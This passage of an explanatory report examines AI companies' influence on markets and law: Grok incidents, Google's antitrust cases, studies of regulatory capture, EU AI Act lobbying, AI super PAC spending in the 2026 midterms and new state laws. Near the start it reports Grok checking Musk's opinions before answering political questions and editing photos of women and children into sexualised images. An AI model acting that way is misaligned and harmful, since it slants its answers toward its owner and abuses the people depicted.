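| July 2025 | Searched for Musk's views before answering questions about subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians | The model had no opinion of its own, so it looked for its maker's | xAI changed the instructions |
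| December 2025 to January 2026 | Edited photos of women, and some of children, to put them in revealing clothing or sexual poses | Musk blamed users for making illegal requests | xAI restricted image editing |

Only some of these episodes served Musk's interests. He gained nothing from Grok's praise of Hitler, which embarrassed the company. The instruction to protect him and Trump from criticism is better evidence of an owner's influence, although xAI claims that an employee acted alone, which outsiders can't check.

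Musk has also said openly that he wants to change some of Grok's answers. In July 2025, Grok's answer to a user was that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day the answer was low birth rates, one of his favourite subjects. The New York Times asked several versions of Grok political questions and found that, by July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, so Musk's control was far from complete.

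Users were an effective check when Grok behaved strangely in public. They noticed most of these problems, and xAI usually responded within days. Users would find it much harder to notice a small shift across thousands of private conversations, especially if it came from training rather than written instructions.

Regulators mattered more in the case of the edited photos. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026, and authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. xAI first limited image editing on X to paying users. That didn't satisfy the regulators, and xAI then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The European Commission had also fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking EU transparency rules. Senior US officials condemned the fine as an attack on an American company, but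 the Commission didn't withdraw it.

Advertisers were a strong check at first. Many left after Musk relaxed the platform's content rules, and in July 2023 he said advertising revenue had fallen by about half. In August 2024 X sued an alliance of advertisers, accusing it of an illegal boycott, and the alliance closed within days. In June 2025 the Federal Trade Commission let two large advertising companies merge on the condition that the merged company not steer clients away from platforms because of their political views. Some advertisers had returned by then.

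This is the best evidence in Musk's case that one lever can strengthen another, because he had become politically powerful by the time the government acted. It isn't conclusive, since the commission's Republican leaders already objected to such boycotts, and some advertisers may have returned simply because X still had a large audience.

Voters and customers also resisted Musk. In April 2025, Wisconsin voters rejected a state supreme court candidate whom he had supported with more than $20 million. His car company, Tesla, delivered 13% fewer cars in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Protests against Musk probably contributed, but Tesla was also converting its factories to build a new version of its best-selling car.

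### Google

Google has a much stronger position in the market. It designs AI chips, rents out computing power and develops the Gemini models. It can offer those models through Search, YouTube and Android. Search and YouTube also influence what billions of people read and watch. Google's influence over the law is more ordinary. It employs lobbyists, as other large companies do, but its head hasn't run a government project.

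The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Google handled about 90% of US searches. In 2021 it paid $26.3 billion, much of it to Apple, to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. About half of all US searches went through these defaults.

The ruling is some of the best evidence available on bundling and data feedback, because the court could make companies hand over documents and testify. Most people keep the default they are given. Bing had about 80% of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it was the default, but only a small share elsewhere. Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined, which helped it improve its results for rare queries. In 2020, Google concluded from a study that it wouldn't lose revenue if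 it made its search results significantly worse.

User data clearly mattered in search, even if it matters less in training a language model. This difference may shrink as chatbots rely more on search engines to find current information.

In September 2025 Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals for its search engine, its Chrome browser or the Gemini app, and ordered it to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. But he let Google keep Chrome, which the Justice Department had wanted it to sell, and continue paying for default placement. He later limited default contracts to one year. Both Google and the government appealed in early 2026.

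How well this check worked is debatable. The court acted against one of the world's richest companies, and it extended the ban to Gemini before Google could use the same kind of contracts to dominate AI. But almost five years passed between the lawsuit and the remedy, and Google kept the most valuable parts of its business.

A second US judge ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the market for online advertising technology, and the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over similar conduct that September. In December 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Google gives itself an unfair advantage in AI by training its models on YouTube videos while forbidding rival developers to do the same.

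Mehta was reluctant to impose harsher measures partly because he thought chatbots had become a more serious threat to Google than any traditional search engine. An Apple executive had testified that searches in Safari fell for the first time in April 2025, which he attributed to people using AI instead. Google replied that its total searches were still growing. In January 2026 Apple chose Google's Gemini to help power Siri, so one of the few companies large enough to resist Google came to depend on it for AI as well as for search payments.

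Google has also had to change its AI after complaints from users. In February 2024 Gemini produced historically false pictures, including some of Black and Asian people in German Second World War uniforms. Google had adjusted the system to show a wider range of people and hadn't allowed for requests where this made no sense. Users posted the pictures online, and within days Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. As with Grok, public embarrassment led the company to act much faster than a court could have made it, but only on problems that users could see.

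## Studies of how AI companies influence rules

Several AI companies have market power, but this doesn't show that they use it to influence the law. Research on the question is recent and relies mostly on interviews, news articles and public comments. It provides fairly good evidence of how AI companies try to influence rules, but much weaker evidence of how often they succeed.

### What policy experts report

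Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, describe 17 interviews with experts on AI policy. Most of the experts worked in the US, in Congress, universities, think tanks or advocacy groups. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. These were the four most common answers:

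| Mechanism | Interviews | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems officials discuss and which solutions they consider | Companies warn officials that regulation would make the US lose an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies and trade associations make their case directly to officials | Industry had 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 |
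| Academic capture | 10 | Companies influence researchers, who then influence officials | Universities without enough computing power depend on companies to study large models |
| Information management | 9 | Companies decide what officials get to know | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |

Seven experts also mentioned status, since officials may defer to people with technical expertise or want to associate with a famous chief executive. Only four thought donations were important at the time, though AI companies have since begun spending heavily on elections.

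Company influence can also be useful. A former congressional staffer recalled a hearing with former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime before joining a cryptocurrency exchange. They gave Congress real expertise, mixed with points that suited their employer.

The numbers show which mechanisms experts considered important, not how often companies used them or whether they worked. Experts may also have been more likely to mention a mechanism because it was on the list. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before the US, Britain or the EU had begun to enforce any rules on general-purpose AI. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy. They named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would probably have disagreed about which policies counted as capture.

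### Counting capture in news articles

Birhane and colleagues tried to count the ways in which companies influence or escape regulation. They divided these into 27 mechanisms in five groups:

- Direct influence on policy includes lobbying, donations and economic threats. For example, a company can withhold its services from a country whose rules it dislikes.
- Conflicting involvement includes the revolving door between government and industry. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in the AI company Mistral and advised it.
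- Market influence includes setting standards through industry groups that leave out everyone else affected by them.
- Elusion of law includes both ignoring laws and interpreting them in self-serving ways. Birhane and colleagues give the example of a company that made users choose between paying and consenting to the use of their data, which they considered only an imitation of compliance with privacy law.
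- Influence over knowledge and public debate includes advertising and research funding. Meta ran a campaign that presented data centres as a benefit to farming towns in Iowa and New Mexico.

The researchers found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common groups were influence over knowledge and debate, and elusion of law. Almost half of the articles also contained an argument that could justify the companies' conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

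The 100 articles come from two different samples. The researchers drew 25 at random from a collection of articles they had chosen for their focus on regulation and capture. The other 75 are Reuters articles published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 10 of the first 25 articles but only about 2 of the 75 from Reuters. The combined figure of 12% mostly reflects how many articles the researchers took from each source.

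The choice of articles also makes capture look nearly universal. All of the first 25 contained at least one mechanism, as expected from how the researchers collected them. So did 64 of the 75 Reuters articles, but these came from periods when governments were negotiating over AI and companies had unusually good reasons to lobby.

Another problem is that the researchers often disagreed. Two of them labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for the remaining 35. For example, both sometimes thought a company had disregarded the law, but only one thought it had also misinterpreted the law by claiming to have obeyed it. Some disagreement is expected with 27 overlapping labels, but having no label in common for over a third of the articles suggests that another team could have reached a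 very different total. The researchers settled their disagreements through discussion and dropped any label they couldn't agree on.

Many of the 27 mechanisms would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture either. A company that breaks copyright law, for example, may do serious harm without influencing any regulator.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure how much capture occurs or whether these mechanisms affect regulation. They still call capture an emergency, and their public summary gives the total, 249, without this caveat. The list of mechanisms is useful for deciding what to investigate, but the count is poor evidence of how much influence companies have.

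### What companies asked for in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lets researchers compare some of the companies' requests with the final law. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal concentrated on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, and said little about general-purpose models. Legislators therefore had to decide how to divide responsibility between a model's developer and the downstream companies that build products with it.

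*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reports that Google, Microsoft and others wanted the EU to regulate downstream companies instead of model developers. OpenAI argued in a paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022, which TIME later obtained, that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI also opposed a proposal to treat AI systems as high-risk if they wrote text that people could mistake for human writing, and suggested that labelling rules would be enough.

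Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies also asked for a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher computation threshold for classing a model as advanced.

| What companies wanted | What the final Act does |
|---|---|
| General-purpose systems not to be high-risk in themselves | Bases high-risk status on use, but adds separate duties for developers of general-purpose models |
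| Labels for AI-written text instead of high-risk status | Requires some labelling and leaves text generation off the high-risk list |
| Duties for downstream companies instead of developers | Puts duties on both |
| A broad exemption for open-source models | Exempts them from some documentation duties unless they pose a "systemic risk" |
| A higher computing threshold | Presumes a systemic risk above 10²⁵ calculations in training, a number the Commission can change |

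OpenAI got most of what it wanted on high-risk status, but this doesn't prove that its paper changed the law. Other companies were making similar requests, and legislators had their own reason to agree, because they had designed the high-risk category around particular uses and it fit poorly with a model that had no particular use. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the European Parliament also added duties for model developers, which companies had hoped to avoid.

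Some companies then tried to get these duties removed. Two people interviewed by Wei and colleagues independently mentioned Cédric O, who had lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. Mistral had powerful allies, but the three governments also had their own reasons for wanting successful European AI companies. The final Act kept binding duties for developers, so Mistral and its allies did not get their main request.

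Birhane and colleagues cite a harsher assessment by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group obtained internal documents and concluded that technology companies had reduced safety duties and secured exemptions for important products. The documents are good evidence of what the companies wanted, but proving that the companies caused the changes would require knowing what legislators would have done without the lobbying.

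It is also debatable which of these changes harmed the public. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives a reason to worry about putting all the duties on downstream companies. In its model, a developer first decides how safe and capable to make a general-purpose system, and a specialist company then adapts it. A weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than it would be with no standard.

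Suppose, for example, that without regulation the developer contributes 4 units of safety and the specialist adds 2, for a total of 6. A new rule then requires the specialist's product to reach 5. The developer knows that the specialist must meet this standard, so it cuts its own contribution to 1. The specialist then adds only the 4 needed to reach 5. In the model, suitable standards for both companies avoid this problem and can improve both safety and performance. If the model is right, the EU served the public better by also putting duties on developers than it would have by doing what Google and Microsoft wanted.

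### The code of practice and the later delay

The AI Act left many details to a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say successive drafts became weaker until human rights protections were optional. Under the final code, published in July 2025, developers of the most advanced models must always assess four dangers: biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. They have more discretion over whether to treat other dangers, including discrimination, as systemic risks.

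AI companies took part in the drafting but disagreed about the result. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta's refusal suggests that the code still contained requirements a large company wanted to avoid, but the companies that signed may have found it easy to accept because it resembled what they already did. To show that companies weakened the code, researchers would need to match the companies' comments on each draft with the changes that followed.

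Companies later asked the EU to simplify the Act, and Birhane and colleagues accuse the Commission of uncritically accepting this request before the Act was fully in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Most of these duties had been due in August 2026. The same law also tightened the rules by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

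The delay was partly due to unfinished technical standards, which companies needed in order to comply. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that some companies might be deliberately slowing down the bodies that write such standards. If so, those companies helped create the problem that justified the delay. This is only one person's suspicion, but researchers could test it by checking whether the companies that asked for more time in the bodies' records later requested a delay.

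### Evidence in public comments

Information management should be easier to study in the US, where federal agencies publish the comments they receive. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. To find out who supplied evidence, they counted references to research, laws, government documents and websites.

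Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many references as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Only individuals cited less than businesses. If companies controlled regulators by overwhelming them with evidence, one would expect business comments to contain the most references.

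Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses, and government documents more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may leave the more formal arguments to their trade associations. A study that looked only at companies' own comments could therefore underestimate the industry's contribution.

The researchers also checked whether organisations mainly cited their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55% of all self-citations. These 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities, so the habit was not confined to industry. However, 64% of businesses' references to their own research were to work that had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

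These results count against the idea that companies dominate written comments by supplying more outside evidence, but companies may still have an information advantage. A company can describe an unpublished test of its own model without citing anything, and a regulator may find this more useful than ten academic papers. The earlier research on toxic substances found that companies sent most of the detailed comments, but detailed comments don't necessarily have the most references.

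The researchers used a language model to find the references, and in a hand-checked sample it missed 10% to 19% of them, depending on the type of reference. They excluded comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. They couldn't test whether references influenced officials, because many of the requests for comments had not yet led to a rule.

Tran and colleagues also describe Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies often discussed comments they rejected, especially ones from wealthy groups. Love argues that they discussed these comments partly to protect their decisions in court.

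### The dispute over whether safety rules are capture

Some critics believe that large companies wanting rules is a greater danger than companies weakening them, because large companies can afford to follow rules and smaller rivals can't. In *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, warns of "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats".

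If every developer had to pay $5 million for a safety audit, it would cost a company that earns $10 billion 0.05% of its revenue, but one that earns $20 million 25%. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* cites analysts who think Europe's data protection law helped large technology companies in this way. In 2023 the heads of Google and OpenAI called for AI regulation. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested licences for the most capable models, which is the kind of barrier Stigler's theory predicts.

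A company can benefit from a rule that others help persuade the public to support. Economists call such alliances "Bootleggers and Baptists", after bans on selling alcohol. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited because they had less legal competition. The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The advocates in such an alliance can be completely sincere, so their sincerity doesn't settle whether the rule is good.

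In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that large technology companies will probably shape any law written specially for AI, and that officials don't know enough about a fast-changing technology to write such laws well. He would rely mainly on laws that already apply to everyone, such as those on fraud, contracts and compensation for harm, which are harder to design for one company's benefit. But Olson's theory of collective action, on which he relies, applies just as well to companies trying to prevent a new law, so we can't predict from the theory alone whether capture will produce too much regulation or too little.

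The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were mostly worried about too little regulation. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted that this was happening. One said that developers' products were not yet commercially successful enough for this to be a goal. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to bear the same costs.

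Others say that companies use accusations of capture to protect themselves from regulation. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these accusations because they come from companies and investors who would benefit if a rule failed. A venture capital firm with shares in many AI start-ups, for example, can present its opposition to a rule as a defence of small companies. The accusation may still be true, but the firm's interest is a reason to treat it with the same scepticism as a large developer's call for regulation.

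Calls for more evidence can also be a delaying tactic. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compare some of these calls with the tobacco industry's methods. They found that 5 of the 17 people who wrote one prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had ties to for-profit companies that the article didn't disclose. One was a vice-president of AI research at Meta. Waiting for evidence can still be sensible when a rule would be costly and hard to reverse. But businesses cited little evidence in the comments Tran and colleagues studied, which is odd if companies consider evidence important.

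Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that techniques companies present as solutions to problems of privacy, fairness and safety also serve as "mechanisms of legal influence" that companies use to resist oversight. One is federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on people's devices. A company could argue that some privacy rules don't apply to it because it never collects the data. Similarly, a developer can offer officials its own safety tests as a reason not to require independent ones.

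Yew and Judge worry that safety work will help companies avoid binding rules, which is almost the opposite of R Street's worry that safety concerns will produce binding rules that help large companies. A company could benefit in both ways by supporting strict rules for its rivals and voluntary ones for itself. The safety techniques may also make AI safer, even if companies use them to avoid binding rules.

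### How to tell the explanations apart

Specific bills are more useful evidence than a company's general statements about regulation, because each explanation is compatible with a chief executive calling for sensible rules. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and outside audits for models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it.

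| Explanation | What one would expect | Evidence from SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers want safety rules as a barrier | Large developers support the bill, or try to extend it to smaller rivals | Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it |
| Companies and investors use the charge of capture to block rules | They oppose the bill even though it exempts small developers | The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it |
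| Companies use voluntary safety work to avoid binding rules | They agree to voluntary testing but oppose the bill | OpenAI agreed to government testing of its models and opposed the bill |
| Companies sincerely want safety rules | They support the bill even if it costs them money | Anthropic said, after amendments, that the benefits probably outweighed the costs |

AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* emphasises that the industry cooperated with government testing but fought even this narrow bill. This contrast supports Yew and Judge's explanation better than R Street's, but other explanations remain possible. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules, which could be a sincere objection to differing state laws or a way to postpone regulation. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would discourage large companies from releasing the open-weight models that start-ups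 depend on. Anthropic already had a safety policy similar to what the bill required, so supporting it may have been easier for Anthropic than for other companies.

If a company asks for regulation in public but tries to weaken it in private, its private requests are the better guide to what it wants. This makes OpenAI's 2022 paper to EU officials valuable evidence. Researchers could also check what people said about AI regulation before they had money at stake, and whether a company's position changed when its interests did.

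The size of an exemption for smaller companies would be especially useful for judging motives. A large developer that wants a rule to keep out competitors should object to the exemption, while someone who opposes the rule only to protect small companies should drop the objection. After a rule takes effect, researchers could compare what it costs large and small developers and see whether fewer new companies enter the market. They would also need to measure whether the rule prevented any harm, because a safety rule can benefit the public even if it also helps the largest companies.

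## Election spending and legislation in 2026

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the US midterm elections of November 2026. The largest donors had already made clear which laws they wanted, so we can check whether they got them. This wasn't possible in the study of mergers and lobbying.

### Two networks of donors

Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future, a network launched in August 2025, wants a single set of light national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

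A rival network, Public First, wants stricter oversight. Its non-profit arm has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the super PACs. The restriction may make little difference, because if Anthropic pays for a group's other work, the group can spend more of its remaining donations on elections.

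| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | One light national framework that overrides state laws | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

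The spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit, which relied on Public First's own numbers for that group's spending. Stan cites a lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs, but that total covers only House and Senate races. It excludes, for example, the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida.

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million to help defeat Sherrod Brown, a senator who was sceptical of cryptocurrency, and other politicians noticed. Fairshake's advertisements avoided the subject of cryptocurrency, and Leading the Future likewise avoided AI in its own. Its Texas advertisements praised one candidate as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super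 PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future's record looks much better than Public First's, but a super PAC can win often by backing candidates who would have won anyway. A super PAC that supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50% chance can expect 38 + 4 = 42 winners out of 48, even if its money has no effect.

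Leading the Future chose mostly safe seats for the general election. In September it endorsed eight candidates, all in races that the election forecaster Cook Political Report considered uncompetitive (Newmoney.gr, 2026). Sledge found that, by late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

The results in competitive races are also hard to interpret. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. The super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side. But over $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money spent in Ohio, where Brown won a return to the Senate, so the total is a poor measure of AI spending.

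Spending on a safe candidate may still be worthwhile, since the experiment with campaign donors suggested that giving money can make it easier to meet senior people. But it doesn't guarantee agreement. Leading the Future supported Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he won and then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was one of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails.

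Public First backed fewer candidates, but some of its winners already had a record on AI. Manny Rutinel helped write Colorado's AI law, and Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, California's vetoed safety bill. Two committed legislators may be more useful to Public First than a dozen who are only grateful for campaign support, although neither could pass a bill alone.

### The Bores primary

The largest fight between the two networks was in June, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He lost the primary after Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him.

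Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, a software company that works for the US immigration authorities. Bores said he had left because of that work. Voters who rejected him weren't necessarily rejecting AI regulation, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Bores had almost twice as much super PAC money behind him as against him, so his defeat doesn't show that the richer side wins. He might have lost without any of this spending, or the attacks might have outweighed Public First's larger budget. Leading the Future opposed Bores as one of the industry's best-known critics, but the candidate who beat him may vote in much the same way.

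The attacks may also have been meant as a warning to other legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said Leading the Future wanted to intimidate them into staying quiet about AI safety. Any such effect would be hard to detect because it would consist of bills that nobody introduced, but there were few public signs of it later in the year. In November, over two dozen House members from both parties joined a new group on AI safety.

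Many OpenAI employees objected to Leading the Future's part in the primary, and Brockman, the company's president, cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million. Employees had no vote in the super PAC's decisions, but Brockman depended on their goodwill. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he wouldn't give again. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

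### South Carolina and the swing to the Democrats

Leading the Future also failed in the competitive general-election race where it spent the most. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican senator for South Carolina, though White puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million. Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, and the seat had looked safe until the final weeks. Graham lost to the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

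Republicans lost all over the country, so AI money may not be what hurt Graham. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost in the closest races. If opposition to Leading the Future had been the main cause of these losses, the Republicans Public First backed should have done better.

NDTV Profit puts Elon Musk's spending at more than $445 million, nearly four times the two networks' combined total. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that about $224 million of it supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won almost all the statewide races. Musk owns an AI developer, but he has many other political aims, so it would be wrong to count all of this as AI money. His losses show that even the largest individual donor can't reliably overcome a strong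 national swing.

### What voters thought about AI

Voters had become more hostile to AI by the election. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

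The 56% figure probably exaggerates how many votes AI changed, because people can tell a pollster that AI was a major factor and still vote for the party they have always supported. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that, in polls before the election, voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that would decide their votes.

The exit poll also combined AI with data centres. People who oppose a data centre because they expect higher electricity bills may have no opinion about safety tests for advanced models. Still, an earlier Pew Research Center survey found that 58% of US adults worried that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, so politicians had good reason to think supporting regulation would be popular.

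### The attempt to override state laws

Leading the Future's main goal was federal preemption of state AI laws. The Senate had already rejected one version in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

President Trump then tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state AI laws,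 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Lawsuits may have led Colorado to replace its 2024 AI Act, which covered the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Before any court ruled, the state passed a weaker law that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". This is probably the best example from 2026 of a state retreating after a company sued over its law. But xAI's lawsuit was not election spending, and legislators may have had other reasons to change the act.

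In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill in June 2026 that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. It would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting.

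After the election, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which federal law would override only weaker state rules. For example, if federal law required an audit every two years and Illinois required one every year, the stricter Illinois rule would survive. Under the July version, the federal rule could displace it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

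The election therefore moved the leading House bill away from what Leading the Future wanted. The new version may still not pass, because Democrats have fewer than the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and Trump can veto it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a state legislator, an industry representative and EPIC's director all doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

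Nvidia's experience shows a company can have more influence over a president than over Congress. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By November 2026, the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. That month Trump lobbied Nvidia's board, which reinstated Huang 11 days after his resignation. His reinstatement makes the resignation much weaker evidence of accountability than it first appeared.

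### New laws in New York, Illinois and California

While Congress argued, three states with a large share of the US AI market passed laws of their own.

| Law | Signed | Who has to comply | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | The largest developers of advanced models | One, when a developer becomes large enough to qualify |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Mainly developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Every year from 2028 |
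| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | September 2026 | AI auditors | Sets standards for auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them |

The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul weakened the bill before signing it by negotiating changes that cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

Illinois SB 315 passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The bill requires developers to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, hire outside auditors to check that they follow it, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audits because there were no established standards for them.

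Legislators kept the audits but made other changes, described in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. They postponed the start from 2027 to 2028 and specified that the law doesn't let private citizens sue. In response to concerns from Anthropic and others, they also clarified what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information. Some of these changes helped companies, but the main duties remained.

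The Illinois law constrains developers only weakly. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the law, says in WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) that auditors check only whether a developer follows its own safety plan. A developer could follow an inadequate plan and still release a dangerous model. The maximum fine is $3 million, or 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the main category and 0.015% for one with revenue of $20 billion.

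OpenAI's support for SB 315 is hard to reconcile with its president's donations to a network that wants to override state laws. The company told Illinois legislators that it preferred federal rules, but that similar laws in several large states could become a national standard in practice. Large developers may accept state laws if those laws are similar. SB 315 places its heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue, so it gives little support to the idea that large developers back safety rules to burden smaller rivals.

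California's two laws deal with who may audit AI. AB 1405, written by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires auditors who check compliance with state law to register, and bars them from auditing their own earlier work. SB 813, written by Jerry McNerney, lets the state give approved auditors a special status. Companies may still want an audit because it could reduce their legal liability if their AI harms someone. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports that, nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom brought some deadlines forward by about a year. He also asked experts how to strengthen the state's existing safety rules.

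### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, set up internal teams to check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors, and have an independent committee of the board review the results.

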